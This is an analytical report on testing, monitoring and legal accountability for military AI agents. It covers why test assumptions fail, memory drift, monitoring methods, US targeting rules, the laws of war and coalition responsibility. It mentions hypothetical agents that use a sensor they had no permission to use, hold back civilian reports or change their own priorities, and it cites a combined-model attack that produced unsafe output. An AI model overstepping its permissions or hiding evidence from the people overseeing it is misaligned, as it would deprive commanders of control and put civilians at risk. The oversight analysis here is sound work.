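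### Eight assumptions behind 240 testing practices

To find out what testers assume, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the source described what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts, in July and August 2026. They kept an assumption only if a method's description stated or directly implied it, which left eight assumptions in four groups.

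| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | Two moves of the same type can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent picks sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is settled before deployment | Someone connects a new tool or database |
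| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory can link the trials |
| Stability | Results stay valid until a declared change | Memory alters behaviour without an update |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents act on text that other agents have written |
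| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent adapts, delegates and works quickly |

They conclude that the properties of agents weaken all eight assumptions. No test can prove that software has no faults, so testers look for a small set of cases that covers as much important behaviour as possible. The assumptions allow that set to represent the untested cases.

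The support for this conclusion is uneven. For composability, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time using either model alone. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, so much of the rest is inferred from how agents work and from the test methods' own descriptions.

The documents Richard and colleagues used are public and come mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. Classified projects may have better methods, and test teams may do useful work that never reaches a formal document. The finding is therefore that published methods do not justify broad confidence in agents, not that a particular agent is unsafe. Richard and colleagues call supervisability the largest remaining gap, but they left it out when they looked for remedies because assessing it requires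 experiments with people.

### Two staffs with the same problem

In one hypothetical case of repeated trials, two staffs give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. The system plans over many steps, and each step uses the results of the one before, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan and finishing time.

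A small chance of divergence at each step adds up quickly. If two runs of an agent have a 5% chance of diverging at each step and never converge again, only about 36% of pairs will still match after 20 steps (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

A tester who runs the system once sees one plan and learns little about the others it could produce. Running it 50 times from the same starting point would show how much its recommendations vary. Suppose 30 runs recommend blocking the northern crossing, 15 blocking the southern one, and 5 watching both. Two staffs who each ran the system once from that starting point would then receive different recommendations about 54% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²).

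Human staffs would also produce different plans, and several can be sound. Variation does more harm when neighbouring headquarters each leave the same crossing open and expect the other to cover it. Variation also makes a single rehearsal poor evidence, because the system may rarely produce the plan that impressed the commander.

### Changes that nobody declares

Test results normally stay valid until somebody changes the configuration, for example by installing a new software version. An agent's memory can alter its behaviour without any such change. After a month of notes about supply runs, the agent may dismiss a column that it would have reported on the first night. Because the version number is the same, nobody is prompted to repeat the 60 trials.

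Memory can also make the original trials less informative. Suppose testers ran the 60 trials in six sessions of ten, and the agent kept its memory within each session. If something it stored early in a session made it succeed or fail on all ten trials, the testers would have six independent results instead of 60. Six successes support a success rate of only about 61% at the same level of confidence (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Wiping the memory before every trial would restore independence, but the testers would then be testing the agent only with an empty memory, and the agent used at the river will have stored information after the first night.

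New connections cause a similar problem. In another of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an allied nation links its own AI system to a coalition's coordinating agent, bringing its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. Technically this adds one connection, but it makes both the list of systems the testers certified and the boundary of what each nation is responsible for out of date.

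Testing each addition on its own would miss problems that arise only in combination. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. Testers of ordinary software often check every pair and accept the remaining risk because most faults there involve only a few factors, but nobody has validated this approach for agents.

### Why a retrieval tool is easier to test

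A keyword search over old patrol reports is much easier to test. Analysts write 200 queries, mark the reports that each should return, and count how many of them the tool finds. The same query on the same archive returns the same list every time, so one run is enough. The score remains a fair guide to later performance as long as the queries and reports stay similar to those in the test.

This contrast is too simple, because the archive grows, officers start asking about things the 200 queries did not cover, and the analysts may have overlooked some relevant reports when they marked the answers. Search tools that rank by similarity of meaning depend on a trained model, and Richard and colleagues cite research which found that such models can perform worse after release as the conditions around them change. They also cite studies in which language models gave different answers to the same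 input under settings that users expected to be deterministic. Even a chatbot with no memory or tools can therefore weaken the assumptions that results are repeatable and that test evidence lasts.

Some agents are also easier to test than the contrast with simpler AI systems suggests. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory, has three fixed tools and stops after five steps is fairly similar to a retrieval tool. Richard and colleagues' review excluded simpler AI systems, so it does not measure how much harder agents are to test.

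### Claims that tests can still support

The published methods cannot establish a broad claim such as "the agent gives commanders reliable support". Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims that could be used in an assurance case, and judge that some could be established if the methods for testing them mature.

One is that the agent is trustworthy for a bounded mission. Makers of self-driving cars define the weather, road types and speeds in which a car may drive itself, then test a sample of situations within those limits. For the river agent, the limits might be six named crossings, four named sensors, no jamming and no authority beyond giving advice. The method transfers imperfectly because an enemy can deliberately push the agent outside its limits, and one who learns about the jamming limit will start jamming. A force would need a way to recognise when the agent has left its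 tested conditions, and staff who can take over.

The vendor Scale AI also recommends starting with a bounded set of staff functions and testing them hard. Its list includes finding relevant doctrine and developing courses of action. Finding doctrine is much easier to test because it is close to retrieval, whereas developing courses of action is the task on which the two staffs received different plans. Bounding a mission requires specifying the conditions and permitted actions as well as the function.

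Testers can check the whole sequence of steps an agent took, not just its final report. An agent might correctly report a column after querying a sensor it had no permission to use, or after misreading one photograph and getting lucky with the next. Scoring only the final report would count both as successes. A check on the recorded steps might require that the agent consulted two independent sources before it recommended a strike. The same check works on every run, however the agent words its report.

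Such checks need someone to define a correct sequence, which is hard when several are reasonable. AI models can grade the sequences more cheaply than experts can. But in the first expert-labelled benchmark of AI graders for agents, none did well on every type of task. Other research found that rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning could change the verdict. Richard and colleagues consider AI graders better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

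Enforceable constraints are probably the easiest to test, because testers can attempt forbidden tool calls and see whether the checker blocks them. The results are evidence only about the actions listed as forbidden.

Testing can also show that variation between runs stays within a declared limit. Testers hold the model, tools and starting memory fixed, run each problem many times and report the spread as well as the average. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time overall might always succeed on eight problems out of ten but only half the time on the other two. A commander would want to know this before using the agent on either of those two.

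Measuring how much results vary between runs also helps testers avoid mistaking chance for progress. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A buyer who ran each of two such systems only once could easily choose the worse one.

### An expiry date and an owner

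Richard and colleagues argue that because an agent can change in use, some of the evidence has to come from deployment and the decision to field it must be ongoing. Test results then need conditions under which they expire. For the river agent, the 95% claim might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if anyone adds a tool or retrains the model, or if a monthly check falls below 95%.

Someone also has to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, with the authority to restrict or suspend the agent when the evidence lapses. Otherwise the 90 days can run out during a busy week and the agent will keep running. An engineer may notice the change of tool, but the person responsible has to decide whether the old results still apply.

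Nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree in advance on a limited range of changes. These precedents don't establish how much an agent's behaviour may change before a force should test it again. Richard and colleagues leave that threshold as an open problem, so the 90 days above is a guess that forces would have to correct with experience.

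Monitoring can reveal some changes before the date. One method runs a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and starting memory that passed the tests, on a sample of the live inputs. If the two versions give different answers about a column, the fielded agent's accumulated memory is a likely reason, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. The comparison does not show which answer is right, since the fielded agent may have stored something useful, and it misses any mistake that both make about a new enemy tactic.

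Another method raises an alarm when the agent's behaviour departs from its recent average. This is good at catching sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If the alarm requires a drop of three percentage points from the week before, the share of columns reported can fall by one point a week, from 95% to 75% over 20 weeks, without triggering it. Comparing each week with the original test result as well would catch the decline in the third week.

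Deleting a false note from the agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent may already have used the note in a summary, passed it to a sub-agent and moved a drone because of it. Engineers would need a record of what came from the note to correct each item. Richard and colleagues found several proposals for doing this, but damage can build up before every copy is corrected. The owner may therefore have to suspend the agent during the repair.

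### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the US defence department published at least three guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* appeared in January and covers software that teams build and update continuously. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* followed in February, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September.

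The AI guidebook was a first attempt. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), presented in a webinar that June, lists the guidebook's topics, which include data, synthetic data and how much of a model testers can see. It also includes an invitation to help with a second version.

Testing after fielding is an accepted idea inside the Pentagon. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a set of slides prepared for its developmental testing office, recommends treating testing as a process instead of a single event. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February, applies a similar principle to cyber security. It requires testing through fielding, sustainment and post-deployment updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department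 Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026). However, updates are declared changes, so a testing schedule tied only to them would miss the effects of an agent's memory between updates.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 makes one part of tracking easier. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The rule concerns code that AI helped to write, but a comparable record for an operational agent would also need to include its tools and the state of its memory. Otherwise, nobody could tell which version of the agent was tested.

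The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects and published the results on 14 October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too few to estimate how common this is. But if a project's own officials do not know about monitoring, probably no one is checking whether its test results still apply.

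By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ.

### Demonstrations, experiments and daily checks

Most public accounts of how military agents perform come from the people who run or build them. The Department of War requires Agent Network and its other priority projects to demonstrate progress every month. A demonstration can prove that a system is able to do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. Six successful monthly demonstrations in a row would support a success rate of only about 61%, as with the six test sessions, and only if the system stayed the same and nobody chose easy problems.

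The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025, called DASH, on AI in battle management. Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, as saying that "all of the hypotheses" proved true, with varying degrees of improvement from language models, agentic workflows and other AI. According to the article's headline, the time fell from ten minutes to ten seconds. An experiment with operators is better evidence than a sales demonstration, but here the organisers are judging their own work. A time saving is also of little use to a commander who doesn't know the error rate at the faster speed.

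Project Agincourt, a new Pentagon effort to buy autonomous and robotic systems, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders promise no system "will be declared ready on paper". Combat provides realism that test ranges lack, but errors discovered there can have serious consequences, and often nobody can establish afterwards what the right answer was. In an exercise, testers can know where every vehicle was. In both settings, the results will be hard to interpret unless somebody writes down beforehand what each system should achieve and under what conditions.

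Army Cyber Command may be best placed to keep collecting evidence, because of the daily checks that MeriTalk describes. If its staff checked 200 randomly chosen outputs from an agent in a week and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.5%. Retraining the agent would make it a different system, so the count would have to start again unless someone could show that the retraining had not changed the tested behaviour.

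## Which rules apply and who answers for the outcome

Good test results would not settle whether a force may lawfully use the river agent or who answers if it helps to kill the wrong people. Governments wrote most of their rules on military autonomy for weapons that pick a target and strike it. The river agent does not fire weapons, but it ranks reports, chooses which ones an officer checks, and starts or delays steps that can lead to a strike.

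### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers the design, testing, fielding and use of two kinds of weapon system, which differ in who selects the target:

- An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it.
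- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. If a commander approves a strike on the column now on the northern road, a missile that homes in on that column is semi-autonomous. If the commander approves strikes on any bridging vehicle that appears before dawn, and the weapon finds the vehicles itself, it is autonomous despite the advance approval.

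The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or unguided or manually guided munitions. It also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this exclusion matters most for a headquarters agent.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes much of what the agent does. Such a weapon may identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, rank the selected ones and time when to fire. But the definition covers these functions only as part of a weapon system, so the directive could apply to a ranking program in a missile battery but not to the same program on a headquarters server.

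The boundary is not entirely clear. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which has long included the related equipment, personnel and services that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. An agent that sends fire orders straight to a gun might count as related equipment, but one that prepares a page for the commander probably would not, because the gun can fire without it.

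| What the agent does | Likely position under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Ranks reports and chooses which ones an officer checks | Outside, because it is not a weapon system |
| Moves an unarmed drone to another crossing | Outside, because the drone is unarmed |
| Isolates part of a computer network | Outside, as a cyber capability |
| Passes a fire order to a battery after an officer selects the target | Arguably inside, as part of a semi-autonomous system |
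| Selects vehicles and orders fire on them with no operator involved | Inside, if the agent and the battery count as one weapon system |

Army Cyber Command's agents are therefore outside the directive, however much freedom the command gives them.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, but they still need realistic testing, a legal review and controls that operators can readily understand.

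Some of the stricter requirements for autonomous weapons would also suit a headquarters agent. Before approving such a weapon for fielding, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data inputs and use. A substantial change to its algorithms or missions requires a new approval. An agent that ranks reports may need both safeguards more than a missile does, because its memory and connections can change every week.

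### American rules under revision

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 wording.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would protect service members and allies if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

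Others want the revision to cover more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive already defines autonomy by the human's role in targeting, so it makes little sense to look only at the drone or missile. The paper proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is in a munition or in software that commands one.

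Under that definition, the directive would still not cover the river agent as long as an officer selected each target. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That test is much broader and could cover an agent that hides a patrol report from the commander. The choice between the two versions would decide whether the new rule applies to systems that influence a commander's attention and timing.

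Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions and warns that people confuse "agentic warfare" with established terms for autonomous weapons. That confusion is a good reason to regulate planning agents separately, because classifying them all as weapons would overwhelm reviewers with supply software.

Targeting doctrine covers the steps before a strike more directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished revision of that doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision envisions moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human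 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That response leaves open who determines which decisions are critical.

The department's ethical principles of 2020 do apply to AI outside weapons. They require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and to remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for putting such principles into practice. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, KJZZ reports. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction".

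One sentence in NSPM-11 holds commanders accountable, but it concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. CSIS reads the memorandum as placing accountability in general at every level of command, which goes further than the text. The memorandum also orders a governance policy, with reporting requirements, for AI in national security systems. This provision is more promising because the policy could cover a headquarters agent whether or not the agent counts as a weapon.

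Companies that supply the models are unlikely to fill the gap. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that forces depend on. If the government keeps that control for itself, it also can't as easily blame a supplier for how it used the system.

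### Article 36 and the meaning of "means or method"

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the weapons it covers, including when a service modifies them.

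The treaty does not define "means" or "method". Lawyers generally use "means" for the weapons and equipment of combat and "method" for the way a force uses them. They disagree about whether either term covers software that informs targeting.

The case for reviewing such software is that it can affect who is killed more than the shell does. A lawyer who reviews an artillery shell does not learn why the battery fired at one column and not another. A force that replaces its old way of finding targets with an agent has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if its guns are the same.

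The objection to reviewing information systems as weapons is that maps, binoculars and intelligence reports also inform targeting, and requiring a weapons review for each would be absurd. Whether an information system is lawful also depends on what people do with its output, not on the system itself.

This objection works for a keyword search but much less well for an agent whose target nominations normally lead to strikes. A sensible test would be whether the force has designed its process so that attacks usually follow from the system's output. The river agent would be a hard case, since its ranking can influence a strike without the agent nominating a target. A state unsure whether the law requires it to review the agent could still do so as a matter of policy.

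A review before purchase would also go out of date. A 2026 opinion article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, proposes repeating the review whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. It cites work by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland on whether the law already requires this. An agent can also change through its memory, so a failed monthly check should trigger a new review.

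### Precautions in attack

The law on precautions binds people, so it applies however a system is defined. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The core of these duties is also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the protocol.

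Suppose the agent recommends striking the column without querying a patrol report that describes families walking among the vehicles. The query would have taken seconds. Fast software can therefore raise the standard of care, because skipping a check is harder to excuse when it takes seconds than when it took a clerk an hour.

The same software can leave an officer with ninety seconds, in which few precautions are feasible. An approaching missile can impose that deadline, but if the target is a column that will still be on the road in an hour, the headquarters created the shortage of time. That shortage should then count as a failure of precaution rather than an excuse. This is an argument about how to apply the duty to take feasible precautions, and courts have not settled it for AI agents.

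The phrase "those who plan" may also cover people involved earlier than the officer who approves the strike. Someone who chooses the sources for a target-nominating agent and sets its thresholds is arguably planning attacks, perhaps months in advance. The agent cannot bear the legal duty, so when it takes over part of the planning, a named person must remain responsible for the precautions that part involves.

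The duty to suspend an attack also depends on when the facts become apparent. If the agent holds back a report of civilians while it waits for a second sensor to confirm it, their presence is not yet apparent to anyone who can recall the aircraft.

### British, Australian, NATO and UN positions

The Cove compares the wording that Australia's partners use:

| Policy | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
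| United Kingdom, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, principles of responsible use (2021, revised 2024) | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility |
| Australia, Defence AI policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness (including Article 36 review), values-based principles and proportionate controls |

The American phrase resembles the others but comes from a directive on weapons, while the other three policies cover defence AI more broadly. An agent that ranks reports could therefore fall outside Directive 3000.09 and still need "appropriate human oversight" under British policy. The American ethical principles of 2020 narrow this difference because they cover AI generally and use nearly the same words as NATO about judgment and care.

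None of these phrases specifies how long an officer should spend on a recommendation or which sources to check. An article in The Cove proposes a matrix that combines five phases of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for AI, from decision support to recommending and carrying out an action. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure. The article doesn't supply these procedures, but it is right that they are needed, because oversight that suits a deliberate plan may be impossible during a time-sensitive strike.

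The long-running UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to those talks in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. In a December 2024 resolution, the General Assembly opened a second track by asking for states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Decision support fits more naturally in that track.

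Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force without human intervention. A system that only makes recommendations is therefore outside the proposed ban, although the people who act on them must still follow the law on precautions.

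### What a commander knew, could have known and could control

A commander who orders an unlawful strike answers for that decision, which is judged by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Under Article 86 of the protocol, a commander can also answer for a subordinate's breach if the commander knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take feasible measures to prevent or punish it. In both cases, a fair judgment depends on what the commander knew, could have known and could control.

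Suppose the strike at the river kills families whom a patrol had reported an hour earlier. The commander did not know about them because the agent never queried the patrol reports. The commander's ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable.

Whether the commander could have known depends partly on the records. If testers had warned that the agent neglects patrol reports, the commander should have asked for those reports. A commander who received no warning, and whose staff kept no list of unused sources, had much less chance of discovering the omission. This gives forces an incentive to keep poor records, which make commanders easier to excuse. To remove that incentive, a force could require the official who fields the agent to keep those records, and treat a missing record as a failure in its own right.

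The commander has less control when the agent leaves little time to decide. If a request arrives ninety seconds before the deadline, the commander has time to refuse it but not to investigate it. Part of the responsibility then belongs to whoever set the deadline, connected the agent to the targeting system or lowered a threshold. These may be three different people, none of whom foresaw the strike. Richard and colleagues add that some behaviour emerges only when agents and operators work together, and is hard to attribute to any one part of the system.

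The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It can investigate, pay compensation and change its procedures. These measures matter to the victims, but compensation paid by the state gives an individual officer little reason to ask for the missing report.

### Should commanders own all the risk?

One way to keep responsibility from being divided is to assign all of it to the commander. A former military cyber operator argues in War on the Rocks that forces should treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and give them a commander's intent. The operator accepts that giving an agent orders does not make it answerable, and concludes that commanders must "own every authority and risk".

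Officers who know in advance that they alone will answer for an agent's actions have good reason to inspect it, limit its tools and refuse to use it when they do not understand it. Making them responsible also fits military practice, since commanders already answer for units they cannot watch constantly.

The comparison with subordinates is weaker for predicting mistakes. War on the Rocks itself cites results in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An officer who saw a sergeant complete the first task would not think to check the second. The author's own experience comes from a home project in which dozens of agents search for underpriced computer hardware. It shows that one person can direct many agents, but the stakes are far lower than in a strike.

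Comparing the agent to a subordinate also has little support in the law. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, and Article 86 concerns breaches by human subordinates. Calling the agent a subordinate would not make its mistake a crime for which the commander is responsible. The rule works better as an internal one, under which the commander must explain what happened and can lose their post.

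Even as an internal rule, making the commander own all the risk is fair only if the commander has enough control over the system. War on the Rocks partly supports this by recommending that units control their own models instead of relying on a vendor's servers. A commander who cannot change the threshold, see the unused sources or switch off the agent should not own all the risk. Otherwise the rule would protect the officials who bought and configured the system by blaming the last person to approve its output.

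### The coalition case

Responsibility is even harder to assign when several nations share a network. In Richard and colleagues' hypothetical case, an allied nation connects its own AI system to a coalition's coordinating agent. For example, Nation A might run that agent, while Nation B's new system supplies the threat estimate for the column and Nation C's aircraft carry out the strike.

B may regard its estimate as mere advice, and its secrecy rules keep it from sharing its source reports with the others. A can see that the estimate moved the column to the top of the list, but not why the estimate was so high. C's commander approves the strike without seeing the reports or B's thresholds, and no one has both the information behind the strike and the authority to stop it.

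An article in The Cove describes a similar moment from the commander's side. An Australian officer receives a strike recommendation from a partner nation's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty of those seconds. The officer asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

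Its legal answer is clear, because an Australian commander answers to Australian law whichever standard the partner built into the tool. But that answer gives the officer no more information. One of the questions it proposes for the legal adviser is more useful in practice, namely whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. If B will not release its reports, C could require confirmation from a source it can inspect and treat B's estimate only as a lead.

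Before the connection goes live, the nations should settle the remaining questions of who answers for each input, whose thresholds apply, which caveats must accompany a recommendation and who may disconnect a system. C should also hear about any change to B's model, because a new version could alter C's strikes even if C has changed nothing.

### What a useful record would hold

Investigators can assign responsibility only if they can reconstruct what the agent and the people around it did. The Cove proposes a record for AI-derived strikes that names the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. This would document the recommendation well, but it would miss the patrol report that never became part of it. A fuller record for the river might look like this:

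| Entry | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources available and consulted | Radar and drone video queried, patrol reports not queried | Could the commander have known about the families? |
| Items dropped | The number and score of each discarded report | Did the agent find the warning and reject it? |
| Thresholds | Review below 70%, lowered from 90% by a named officer | Who accepted the extra errors? |
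| Gates passed | Target nomination opened by two sensor detections at 02:10 | Which rule or person let the process continue? |
| Consent | Commander approved at 02:40 after 85 seconds, photographs unopened | What could the approver have noticed? |
| System state | Model version, connected tools and a copy of the memory | Was this the agent that passed its tests? |

The list of dropped items does not have to be large. At 200 bytes each, entries for 10,000 reports take about 2 megabytes a night if the reports stay in their original databases.

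The control loop should write these entries, and neither the model nor the operators should be able to edit them. Investigators can also keep the agent's own explanation but should not rely on it. They should interpret the consent entry carefully, because a time of eighty-five seconds could mean that the officer was careless or that the system allowed only ninety seconds to respond.

The Pentagon's September 2026 rules on AI-assisted coding already assign responsibility more precisely. MeriTalk reports that developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. A department can therefore name the responsible people in advance, and it could do the same for AI agents in military operations.

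People can't check an agent's records unless they know the agent exists. The defence intelligence security official who told Defense One that governing every agent would be nearly impossible also described widespread enthusiasm for letting people build their own. Illia Pashkov, the agent developer, said the danger was a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

The official is probably right if governing means giving every agent the same scrutiny. An hour's review for each of the 100,000 agents that Pentagon staff have built would take about 55 working years. But an automatic inventory could record each agent's owner, purpose, data, tools and expiry date at creation. If 2% of the agents could task a sensor, message another headquarters or influence a target list, reviewing those would take just over one working year. The inventory would have to update automatically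 whenever an agent gained a tool, because the new tool could put it in the group that needs review. Agents could automatically lose access if their owners had left or their expiry dates had passed, until someone took responsibility for them.
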